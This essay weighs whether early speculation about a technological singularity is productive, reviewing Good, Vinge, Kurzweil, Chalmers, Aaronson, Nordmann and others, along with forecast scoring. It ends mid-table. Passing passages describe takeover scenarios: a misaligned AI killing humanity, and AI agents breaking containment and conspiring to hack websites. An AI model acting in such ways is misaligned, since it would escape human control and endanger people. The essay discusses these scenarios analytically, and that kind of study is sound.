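# Whether early analysis of a technological singularity can make progress: the arguments and the record of past forecasts

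## What is in dispute: the singularity, early speculation and the meaning of progress

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence drives change so fast that it transforms human affairs. Mathematicians began to discuss the possibility in the 1950s and 1960s. Most of the best-known writing on it is early-stage speculation, which is analysis of a technology before either it or a working precursor exists to be measured.

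Critics hold that early speculation about a singularity is unproductive, because people who write before the relevant science exists mostly predict wrongly, warn of the wrong dangers and miss the real ones. Defenders hold that it can make progress by sharpening questions and working out what different assumptions would imply. Some hold that it can justify preparation even if its forecasts are weak, since a modest chance of an enormous event is reason enough to think ahead. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) holds both of these last two views in *The Singularity*. He thinks people can reason about speculative outcomes with some rigour, and that even a small chance of a singularity makes it worth asking what form it might take and whether anyone could influence it.

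### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The central argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided, Good added, that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". (Chalmers leaves out this proviso when he quotes the passage.) Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. His paper opens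 with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he did not intend it mainly as a warning.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He credited Good with seeing the essence of the runaway but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. A machine of the sort Good described would not be humanity's tool, Vinge wrote, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits". He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become "awake", large computer networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He saw no way to stop the process, because he thought every advance in automation gives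 its owner a military or economic edge, and a country that forbids such advances only ensures that someone else makes them first.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a popular audience with an argument from trends. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he claims that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade. He says most people miss this because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so they project the current pace forward. If each decade of the twenty-first century has double the pace of the one before, starting at twice the pace of the year 2000, the century would bring 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or a little over 20,000, years of progress at the 2000 rate, which is about the figure Kurzweil gives. In his questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, he expects the hardware and software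 for human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s and sets the singularity itself at 2045. The research group AI Impacts, in its page *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructs the 2045 date as an extrapolation of hardware trends plus a guess about how much computation it would take to disrupt human society, so the date depends as much on the guess as on the trends.

### Three senses of "singularity"

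The word "singularity" was used in this context before Vinge. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of ever-accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann was referring to ordinary progress, whereas Vinge himself meant the creation of superhuman minds. The word has since gained more uses, and *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites a list of nine overlapping theories. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) gives the most useful classification, on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. He identifies three schools and distinguishes a modest core claim from a strong one within each.

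The core claim of Kurzweil's *accelerating trends* school is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so one can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive. Kurzweil concedes that nobody can predict the fate of a single project or company, but he compares technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour is predictable even though the path of a single molecule is not. Fisher and Severini trace this style of reasoning to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction and later predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

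On one view, the singularity is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. The core claim is that minds smarter than ours would make the future different in kind from anything in our past. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be at least as clever as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky's example is the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you can predict only if you play at its level. But a weak player who cannot foresee any of Deep Blue's moves can still foresee that it will win, so the example supports less than the strong claim. Kurzweil, who borrows the image of a black hole's event horizon, similarly replies that physicists have drawn conclusions about black holes without ever having been inside one.

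An *intelligence explosion* is Good's feedback loop, in which machines improve the design of machines. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits. Chalmers treats the explosion as the core meaning of "singularity". He distinguishes this from a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. If machines that design their own successors double in speed after two years, then after one more year, then after six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Chalmers grants that physics as we know it rules this out, but the process could still go far beyond human ability before it stopped.

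Yudkowsky points out that the three core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. Extending today's hardware curves to 2099, past the arrival of machines cleverer than people, contradicts the horizon claim because it predicts what lies beyond the horizon. It also contradicts the strong form of the explosion claim, since progress driven by much faster minds should outpace the old curve. Evidence for one sense of the singularity therefore does not automatically support another. For example, a century of falling computer prices is good evidence for a trend, but very limited evidence about whether a machine could redesign itself.

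Whether a prediction has come true also depends on which sense of "singularity" is meant. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity was under way, he described one continuing exponential trend with no decisive tipping point. Such a trend would not by itself fulfil Vinge's forecast, because Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential feature of the singularity.

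### Dates, conditionals and warnings

Vinge's paper contains three kinds of claim that readers easily confuse. The first is a dated forecast, a claim that a stated event will happen by a stated time. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The second is a conditional claim, about what would follow if the technology existed. He claimed that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster and will include the creation of still more intelligent entities at shorter and shorter intervals. The third is a warning, a claim that a technology will or may cause a stated harm. The harm he named was the physical extinction of the human race.

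These claims fail in different ways. The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, so Good's date was wrong, but that doesn't affect his conditional claim. Refuting that claim would take an ultraintelligent machine that could not improve on its own design, or a good argument that machine design gets harder faster than the designers get cleverer. A warning that something *may* happen is not refuted by many years in which it doesn't, and if people heeded the warning, that may be why it didn't happen.

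This makes conditional claims and warnings fairly safe to hold. If the condition is never met, the claim is never tested, and a careless author can keep adding conditions until nothing could count against it. Chalmers argues only that superintelligence will come absent "defeaters", meaning things that stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. He is aware of the danger of empty conditions, and does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because doing so would make his conclusion nearly trivial.

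The three kinds of claim are not completely independent, because they may share a premise. Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021. Chalmers notes that this estimate relied on extrapolating hardware trends, whereas he thinks the main bottleneck is software. If a date fails because faster chips were never going to be enough, then every conditional claim that assumes they are enough rests on a false premise too. Good's conditional assumes nothing about chips, so that failure would not count against it. A long run of missed dates is also some reason to trust a person's judgement less on undated matters, but anyone can still inspect that person's arguments directly.

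Forecasters can also fail by omission, when they do not name a harm or development that later happens. Checking a forecaster's predictions one by one will not reveal omissions, so one has to start from what happened and look back at what forecasters of the time said.

### What would count as progress

The obvious sign of progress in an established science is a prediction that comes true. Predictions about a technology that may be fifty years away can't be checked in time for this test to be useful, but there are four other tests.

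The least demanding test of progress is whether concepts have become clearer. Yudkowsky's sorting of the schools passes it, and so does a later paper from the research organisation Forethought. *Three types of intelligence explosion* divides Good's idea according to what the machines would have to improve: software alone, software and chip technology, or both of these and chip production. Someone who doubts that machines will soon be building chip factories can now see that this is a reason to doubt the last version but not the first.

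A more demanding test is whether people have derived conclusions from explicit premises. Chalmers uses "AI" to mean machine intelligence of at least human level, "AI+" to mean intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and "AI++" to mean intelligence as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI; that if there is AI, there will be AI+; that if there is AI+, there will be AI++; and therefore that there will be AI++. He gives rough time limits of "within centuries" for the first step and "within decades" for each of the other two. An opponent must then choose which premise to deny and accept what follows from denying it, though stating the argument this way does not make it true.

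Another question is whether anyone finds and corrects errors. Chalmers reports that Yudkowsky's 1996 article is now labeled "obsolete", and in later work Yudkowsky endorses neither the date nor the argument from hardware. Vinge made his forecast easier to check by describing what people would see if he was wrong. In that case, the hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed to sustain them, and nothing would ever "wake up".

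The hardest test is whether the speculation leads to better decisions. Kurzweil says he testified to the US Congress on a proposal for a rapid-response system against new engineered viruses, which was an attempt to turn speculation into policy. But speculation passes the test only if somebody acts on the advice and the action turns out better than what they would otherwise have done, which is rarely easy to judge.

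A sceptic can fairly object that the tests of concepts and derivations are too easy to pass. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, recall that the astronomer Martin Rees compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. Theologians have drawn fine distinctions and deduced things from premises for centuries, and a discussion can do both without ever being tested against the world. Corrections and decisions are harder to fake and deserve more weight. But Burden and colleagues also quote Alan Turing's remark that conjectures do no harm so long as everyone can tell them from proved facts, and that they "suggest useful lines of research". If he is right, some of the value of early speculation will appear only in other people's later work, where it is easy to overlook.

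### Scoring forecasts

Dated forecasts can at least be scored numerically. The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of a forecaster's checkable predictions that came true. It is easy to understand, but forecasters can inflate it by predicting things that were going to happen anyway. It also doesn't account for how confident the forecaster was.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

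The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is a single number that measures the accuracy of a set of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which is recorded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible.

Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions at 90% and five come true. If the penalty for each forecast is its squared error, each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the average penalty is (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.41. A second forecaster who says 50% for the same ten events, claiming no knowledge of how they will turn out, does better, with a penalty of 0.25 on each forecast whatever happens.

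The second forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since half of the events happened, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell the ten events apart. A third who said 90% for the five events that happened and 10% for the five that did not would score 0.01. So the Brier score rewards distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones as well as being honest about confidence. It also gives forecasters no reason to state a probability other than the one they believe. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, and can reduce it to zero by stating q = p.

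Little of the classic writing on the singularity can be given a Brier score. Good wrote "more probable than not", which means above 50%, but he did not say how far above. His forecast missed, so it would score 0.26 if he meant 51% and 0.81 if he meant 90%. Vinge said he would be surprised to be wrong and Kurzweil named a year, but neither gave a probability. We can mark such forecasts right or wrong once their dates have passed, but measuring anyone's calibration takes dozens of forecasts with probabilities attached.

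## The case that early speculation is unproductive

The more interesting sceptics object to the reasoning behind early forecasts rather than to missed dates. They think people reason badly about a technology before the science behind it exists, so even a forecaster with a good record would mostly be wasting attention. Their arguments have little in common. One is about a logical error, another is about the order in which researchers can answer questions, and Karl Popper thought his was close to a proof.

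### The "if" that becomes a "then"

In the early 2000s, promoters of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, expected it to lead to brain implants, thought-reading machines and indefinitely long lives. Ethicists began to debate whether these would be good. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) objected to how they framed the debate. He argued that they typically suppose some technology is possible, then name a consequence that demands immediate attention, as if the improbable technology were already on its way. He calls this "foreshortening the conditional".

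Nordmann's clearest example is immortality. Someone might say that if we could ever halt ageing, we would face the question of whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. Nordmann accepts this conditional as true and legitimate. The foreshortened version is that anyone who doubts that research can bring immortality within a relevant period is complicit in murder. This accuses people who have no treatment to withhold, because they doubt one is coming. It also assumes that the research is likely to succeed fairly soon, for which the speaker has given no evidence. If the chance of success within fifty years is 2%, the original conditional can still be certainly true, but there is a 98% chance that nobody will have to answer its question in that time.

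Nordmann contrasts this with global warming. When people said that the Netherlands would be under water within a few decades if present trends continued, he says, public discussion immediately turned to whether the trend was real, whether it would continue and what might slow it. Nobody had to assume a scientific breakthrough, and nobody asked ethicists to work out how people should live under the sea. He slightly overstates the contrast, since low-lying countries do plan for land they may lose. But they base those plans on measurements, and he wants people who discuss future technology to do the same.

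It is unclear how many people make this mistake. Nordmann wrote the sentence about murder himself. The closest remark he quotes is from Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research on ageing and sees no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. That is a moral claim and doesn't address when anyone will defeat ageing. The evidence against journalists is better. A *Guardian* article assured readers that routine brain implants within thirty years were not far-fetched, since this was the most conservative of a range of scenarios. It treated the existence of wilder forecasts as a reason to believe this one.

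Nordmann also quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. In 2002 paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits a minute by concentrating, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. "Assuming a similar rate of progress", the minutes say, such devices might match natural speech by 2020. Two data points are too few to support any date. If the rate kept rising by the same number of bits each year, patients would manage about 22 letters a minute in 2020. If it kept multiplying twentyfold every four years, they would reach ordinary speech, about 150 words a minute, in about 2013. His own, more basic objection is that the patients were learning to control a device by concentrating, and getting faster at that is not progress towards reading thoughts, since nobody has shown that a thought is a thing located in one person's brain.

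Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, makes the same complaint about the singularity. Its believers, he says, take Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months, and extend it to biology, medicine and the mind. The law held for chips partly because manufacturers adopted it as a target and spent vast sums on meeting it, and nobody has set such a target for the rest of technology. He doubts that progress has sped up at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, and he thinks the inventions of his own lifetime have mattered less. This comparison is weak evidence, since anyone can choose a list of inventions to suit their case, but the point about Moore's law is sound. It counts against the accelerating-trends version of the singularity, though not against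 Good's argument, which doesn't depend on a trend.

Nordmann's argument is weakest against a passage he quotes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wrote in 2006 that assuming human-level AI is impossible or thousands of years away is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and concluded that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann thinks Bostrom is inferring even odds from uncertainty, and compares this to creationists who want equal standing because biologists cannot offer absolute proof. The phrase "at least as unwarranted" does support that reading, but Bostrom's conclusion doesn't require even odds. A 5% chance would be enough to make the possibility worth considering. Nordmann called such machines "incredible" and gave no estimate, but declining to think about a possibility also relies on a guess about how likely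 it is.

The argument therefore holds as a rule against inferring that something will happen from the fact that it could. It does not apply to writers who keep the scenario conditional and say how likely they think the condition is. Nordmann more or less agrees. He allows philosophers to use improbable scenarios, such as Descartes's deceiving demon, as long as they learn from them without believing them.

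### Is ethical concern a scarce resource?

Another of Nordmann's arguments would apply even to people who reason carefully. Ethical concern is limited, he says, and people who devote it to incredible futures have less for real problems. While ethicists were debating machines that read minds, doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes relieve tremors and severe depression and can also change a patient's moods. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) makes a similar argument in response to the editors of a book on nanoethics, who had argued that even remote scenarios merit consideration because raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this leaves out the other concerns one could have looked into with the same effort.

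It isn't clear, though, that the amount of ethical concern is fixed. Nordmann and Rip recall complaints in 2003 about a shortage of serious work on the ethics of nanotechnology. Six years later they counted a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers. They think most of this work was too futuristic, but they don't sort the papers by topic or show that the futurists would otherwise have written about deep-brain stimulation. Exciting scenarios may well have attracted people who would otherwise have contributed nothing.

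Soon after Nordmann's paper, other ethicists replied that even if the amount of ethical concern is fixed, scarcity only means that people have to choose where to direct it. They argued that this choice should depend on how much good would come of thinking about a scenario, and that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance. Some would keep the work but call it explorative philosophy, which at least makes it harder to mistake for advice about a forthcoming product. In *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, Michelfelder (2011) draws on the history of environmental ethics to defend speculation. She holds that it can bring out neglected values, suggest new ways to frame an issue and, most importantly, let people raise questions that would otherwise go unasked. These are real benefits, but most of them could come from the thought experiments Nordmann already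 allows, and they don't show that ethicists would do better to spend their next hour on speculation than on deep-brain stimulation.

A better reply draws on a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. People can most easily influence a technology early on, when they know least about its effects, and by the time they know the effects, the technology is hard to change. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, argues that Nordmann's idea of anticipation, as preparing on the basis of knowledge of what will come, is too narrow. Urueña distinguishes predictive, strategic, exploratory and "critical-hermeneutic" approaches, and mainly defends the last, in which people examine the futures that others are already promising and debate how plausible and desirable they are. Since Nordmann also wants people to assess such visions, much of this disagreement is about what to call anticipation.

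Nordmann also suggests that scenarios deserve attention if they underwrite research that somebody is currently funding. This test would have excluded most talk of superintelligence in 2007, but it now makes the subject a proper one for ethicists. Grba (2025) reports with disapproval in *Insidious Imaginaries* that leading AI companies raise concerns about the dangers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities across a wide range of tasks, and often argue that only the prominent companies should have a licence to build it. But a subject passes Nordmann's test only after the research has been funded, and on Collingridge's account changing course has already become harder by then.

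Grba, an artist and researcher, thinks waste is the lesser problem. He judges speculative thinking about AI "futile, counterproductive, or dangerous", and much of the danger lies in its influence. Researchers who study threats to human survival have won money from technology entrepreneurs and advisory posts with companies and governments, so weak reasoning can reach people who are able to act on it. His main example is a 2019 paper in which Bostrom asks how a civilisation could protect itself if some future invention made it easy to destroy. Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers order pre-emptive strikes on anyone who seems about to cause a catastrophe. Grba fears that this could inspire authoritarian governments. (Bostrom notes in the paper that he chose the Orwellian name on purpose.)

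Grba cites no government that has taken up the idea, so the example shows only a possible harm. Even if the harm were real, speculation that changes what governments and companies do would not be futile. It might be mistaken, but the remedy would be to scrutinize the reasoning more closely, which requires thinking about the same hypothetical machines.

### Easier questions first

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) answered Kurzweil's book with five reasons for not spending his own life on the subject. The first, and in his view the most important, is that there are vastly easier questions we also can't answer and would probably have to answer first. He compares the problem to P versus NP, the central open question in his field, which asks roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Theorists can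 state the question precisely but have no idea how to settle it, so they learn to look for an easier question whose answer would bring them closer. If someone asks how long the original will take, they hedge. Mathematicians did eventually prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but for most of its history nobody could usefully estimate how far away a proof was.

Aaronson's second reason is that the more distant a goal is, the more likely an unforeseen discovery will show it was the wrong goal. He could not name a discovery that would make uploading brains to computers look silly, but he thought the lack of a counterargument mattered less the more time there was for one to appear. He also asked whether anyone could find a pre-1950 forecast of the twenty-first century that didn't now seem mostly quaint.

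Aaronson's remaining reasons are more personal. He thought other people were already saying whatever was worth saying about the singularity. The "doomsday argument", according to which we are unlikely to be among the very earliest humans and so should not count on a vast future, had made him less optimistic. His impression after some years in AI research was of a lively field with a long way to go. If forced to guess, he wrote, he would say that human-level AI needed "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

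Most of this is advice about where one computer scientist should put his effort. Aaronson found nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the singularity, just as a few should perhaps worry about asteroid collisions. His guess of centuries or millennia, however, is a forecast, and Yudkowsky challenged it in the comments under the essay. He said Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with positive knowledge that it was difficult and far away. Yudkowsky argued that we understand what it takes to make a star out of hydrogen well enough to know that a clever shortcut is unlikely, but we have no such understanding of AI. He wrote that powered flight and atomic energy looked fifty years away or impossible both when they were a hundred years away and when they were five years away.

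If he is right about that, the fact that AI looks impossible is not evidence that it is far off, because people would be about as likely to think so five years before a breakthrough as a hundred years before it. The same reasoning doesn't show that AI is near, and Yudkowsky said the timing was hard to predict either way. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, pointed out that two of the reasons are in tension. If distant goals tend to be overturned, few fields can have reached a goal by working towards it for millennia, and he could think of essentially none that had.

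*No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) reprints a later comment in which Aaronson wrote that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". Deep learning is the method behind most current AI, in which large networks of simple computing units adjust themselves to fit data. Aaronson had known of Kurzweil's thesis that human-level AI would follow once machines had as many computing cycles as the brain, but had thought it one of the stupidest he had ever heard. He had reasoned that somebody would first have to find out what to do with the cycles, and that this research might take centuries.

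This repeats the argument about prerequisites, which failed because some of the prerequisites weren't needed. People built large language models, systems such as ChatGPT that learn from enormous amounts of text, without first working out how intelligence works. They largely made existing kinds of network bigger. Aaronson's post *On being wrong about AI* (2023) points out that nobody yet understands deep learning well enough to predict which abilities will appear at which scale. In a comment on the post, the machine-learning theorist Misha Belkin added that researchers in 2010 thought they understood learning theory reasonably well, and that the theory suggested such progress was impossible by any method in the foreseeable future. Researchers therefore had what looked like positive evidence of difficulty, but it misled them.

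Aaronson still defends part of his old view. Yudkowsky had expected someone to find a revolutionary "key" to AI, and nobody did. Hardly anyone foresaw what larger networks would do, and Kurzweil, who came closest, gave dates too precise for Aaronson to believe they came from a sound method. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knows of no principle that would have given him the right answer. He was right that unforeseen discoveries would upset people's expectations, but he had expected those discoveries to discredit the goal, and they seem to have brought it closer.

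Aaronson now thinks he was mistaken about the burden of proof. He had demanded proof only from people who expected a dramatic change, and none from people who expected things to go on as before. On a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky, he had said that his uncertainty was "in the exponent", meaning that he could not tell whether AI would take tens, hundreds or thousands of years. Taken literally, that is not a sceptical position, because someone who gave equal probability to each tenfold range between ten and ten thousand years would give AI a one-in-three chance of arriving within a century. He concludes that one must never use radical ignorance as an excuse to assume that everything will stay basically the same. The same point applies equally to Nordmann's complaint against Bostrom.

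Aaronson's present view differs from both Kurzweil's and Yudkowsky's. He went to work at OpenAI on the theory of AI safety. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* he said that he did not fully accept Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a misaligned AI sooner or later kills everyone. He has put its probability at about 2%, and jokes that he got this figure by taking the geometric mean of the 50% that one set of friends would call sane and the 0.1% that the others would. He gives a much higher probability to some catastrophe in which AI plays a part. He also suggested that perhaps he should give up prediction and only draw valid conclusions from premises and clarify scenarios. *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* clarifies some scenarios with a decision tree of possible futures that he drew up with his colleague Boaz Barak.

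Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago sceptics like him also said a superintelligence would not emerge from a hacker's basement and take over the world unannounced. They expected people to see many warning signs first, such as AI agents that broke out of containment and conspired with one another to hack websites. Although these sceptics thought early speculation was fantasy, their prediction was itself early speculation, and it was useful because it identified signs to watch for.

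### Popper on knowledge that nobody has yet

If Popper's argument worked, there would be no need to look at anyone's track record. *The Poverty of Historicism*, which he published as a book in 1957, is an attack on the belief that history follows laws from which we can foretell its course. He sets out the core of it in the preface:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
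2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.

The argument depends on the second premise. If knowledge grows, Popper says, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Predicting the content of a future theory would require stating the theory, which would mean we already had it. He thought he could show that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to work out its own future results before it has them, and that the same is true of a society of predictors. Predictions about a singularity seem especially vulnerable to this argument, because new knowledge would drive almost all of the events they describe.

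Popper's argument rules out stating a discovery before anyone has made it, but not predicting that some discovery will happen or estimating how likely it is. For decades, chip makers correctly expected chips to be denser in ten years without knowing how they would design them. Similarly, someone can say today that there is a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2050 without contradiction, because they aren't stating how to build it. The estimate may be worthless, but finding that out would require scoring many similar forecasts, and Popper's logic can't establish it in advance.

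Popper says his argument still allows social scientists to make conditional predictions, that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. Elsewhere in the book he contrasts a forecast that a typhoon is coming with the statement that a shelter must be built in a certain way to withstand one. Good's claim about ultraintelligent machines is conditional, like the statement about the shelter, while Vinge's dates are forecasts, like the one about the typhoon. But part of Popper's point still applies to conditional predictions. The speed of an intelligence explosion would depend on how hard the next improvements are to find, and nobody can know that before anyone has looked for them.

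His separate argument that trends are not laws is a stronger objection to Kurzweil. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it, and one that has held for centuries can change within a decade. Anyone who projects a trend therefore needs to explain what keeps it going and why that will continue. Nordmann's remark that manufacturers made Moore's law come true is one such explanation, and it is also a reason not to expect the same curve where nobody is paying to sustain it.

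Grba offers a newer version of the argument from unpredictability. He argues that the arrival of superintelligence or a singularity would be a unique event, so nobody can calibrate predictions of it against historical precedents, and he concludes that most speculation about AI has no legitimate place in policy-making. But calibration is a property of a forecaster over many forecasts, each of which can concern an event that happens only once, such as a particular election. Uniqueness does deprive forecasters of an agreed reference class, the set of past cases from which to take a base rate. Someone who compares AI with electricity will get very different numbers from someone who compares it with the appearance of the human species. That is a good reason for wide uncertainty, but as with Aaronson's exponent, such uncertainty doesn't favour the sceptic.

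Grba also makes claims about machines that don't exist. He says there is no reason to believe that software designed to pursue a fixed goal could adopt domination as its ultimate purpose without human input. He may be right, but if the lack of precedents disqualifies Bostrom's claims about superintelligence, it also disqualifies his.

### A future defined as unpredictable

If the singularity is defined as a horizon, it is unpredictable by definition. A critic can object that this leaves nothing to analyse, because if we can know nothing about what lies beyond the horizon, any claim about it is pointless. Others complain that the definition doesn't pick out anything special. Nobody can predict the stock market, the weather on a given day next year, or how teenagers will use their phones in twenty years, so by this definition we have always been living through singularities. They add that futurists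 were already bad at prediction, so it is hard to see why an unpredictable future needs a new name.

Both objections treat predictability as all or nothing, but people can know the constraints on a process without knowing its details. Nobody knows tomorrow's share prices, but investors have a fair idea of how much prices swing in an ordinary year. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but they know July will be warmer than January. Similarly, a weak chess player knows that Deep Blue will win without knowing which moves it will make.

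Some physical limits would apply to any intelligence. A civilisation spreading in all directions can't outrun light, so after *t* years it occupies at most a sphere with a radius of *t* light years and a volume of (4/3)π*t*³ cubic light years. In the long run, the matter available for computing can therefore grow no faster than the cube of time. An exponential eventually outgrows a cube, so as far as known physics goes, exponential growth can't continue forever. This limit is about as certain as such things get, but computing power could double a great many times before coming near it, so it is almost no help in predicting the present century.

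Aaronson found it hard to accept that the machines would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. Finite automata, the simplest computing devices, cannot do everything that a general-purpose computer can, but on the standard theory no machine surpasses the general-purpose computer in the same way. Past a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, and only the speed differs. If that holds for minds, we could understand a mind that thinks ten thousand times faster than ours by playing its history in slow motion. This is a fair answer to the claim that superhuman minds must be incomprehensible in principle, provided that human thought, helped by pencil and paper, counts as general-purpose computation. In practice it may not help much, since following one year of that mind's thinking would take us ten thousand years.

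The objection is stronger against vague uses of "superintelligence" or "singularity". Grba remarks that in many stories about the future, one can replace these words with "magic" or "deity" without changing the meaning. This is not true of Good's argument, which relies on the premise that machine design is an intellectual activity. That premise becomes irrelevant if "magic" replaces his machine. But a promise that superintelligence will end poverty, with no account of how, reads just as well with "magic" in it, and a sceptic is entitled to ignore it until someone explains how.

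Vinge himself thought people could reason about the future. In the abstract of his 1993 paper, he predicts that the human era will end shortly after people acquire the means to create superhuman intelligence, then asks whether this is avoidable and, if not, whether people can guide events. If we could know nothing about what follows the singularity, no way of approaching it would be better than any other, and there would be no point in asking these questions.

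## The case that early analysis can make progress

One way to answer sceptics such as Nordmann and Aaronson is to check whether later writers improved on an idea proposed long before anyone could test it. The intelligence explosion is the obvious test case. Good described it in one paragraph in 1965, and in 2026 economists published estimates of how close AI companies are to starting one.

### From "unquestionably" to a premise one can deny

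An intelligence explosion would not necessarily follow once a machine could design better machines than people can, though Good thought it "unquestionably" would. Suppose the first such machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, which designs one that is 5% more intelligent, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, yet intelligence never gets more than about 21% above where it started. If every gain is 10% instead, the 73rd successor is about a thousand times as intelligent as the first machine. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good's sentence as an example of the mistake of treating the full automation of AI research as enough to make progress accelerate, when diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent it.

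Chalmers's version, published 45 years later, fills in the steps. He offers two arguments for his first premise, that there will be human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a physical system, so a good enough computer could eventually emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it too. His second premise, that AI leads to AI+ (AI of greater than human intelligence), depends on whether people reach AI by an "extendible method", one that yields more intelligent systems as they improve it. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't lead to children with superhuman intelligence. Programming a machine or training it to learn is probably extendible, but copying a brain may not be.

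The third premise, that AI+ leads to AI++, introduces the explosion. Chalmers supports it with a "proportionality thesis": whenever a designer becomes more intelligent, its skill at designing other intelligent systems rises in proportion. If the thesis is false, the gains shrink with each step, as in the series 10%, 5%, 2.5%. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only a little better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important.

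The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, raises two objections to this. Turing worked at the very start of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so his case can't show that returns would persist through many rounds of self-improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with skill at design. Thorstad says many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design intelligent systems. Both objections succeed, although they leave the thesis unsupported rather than refuted, and anyone who wants to defend Good now knows what they have to show.

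In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky made this a quantitative question about what he called the returns on cognitive reinvestment. If a system uses its intellectual work to improve itself, how much more intellectual work can the improved system do? He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each fission sets off more than one other on average and dies out if it sets off fewer. His evidence was indirect and included the growth of our ancestors' brains, Moore's law and the history of chess programs. People who disagreed with him read the same evidence differently, so he proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which curves it thought history had already ruled out, though he left most of that work to others.

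### What the exponent does

The simplest curve of this kind comes from the equation dI/dt = k·I^p. Here I is the level of machine intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it rises, and k sets the initial pace. The exponent p determines how strongly existing machine intelligence speeds up further improvement. If I starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, intelligence initially grows at 10% a year whatever the value of p.

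| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
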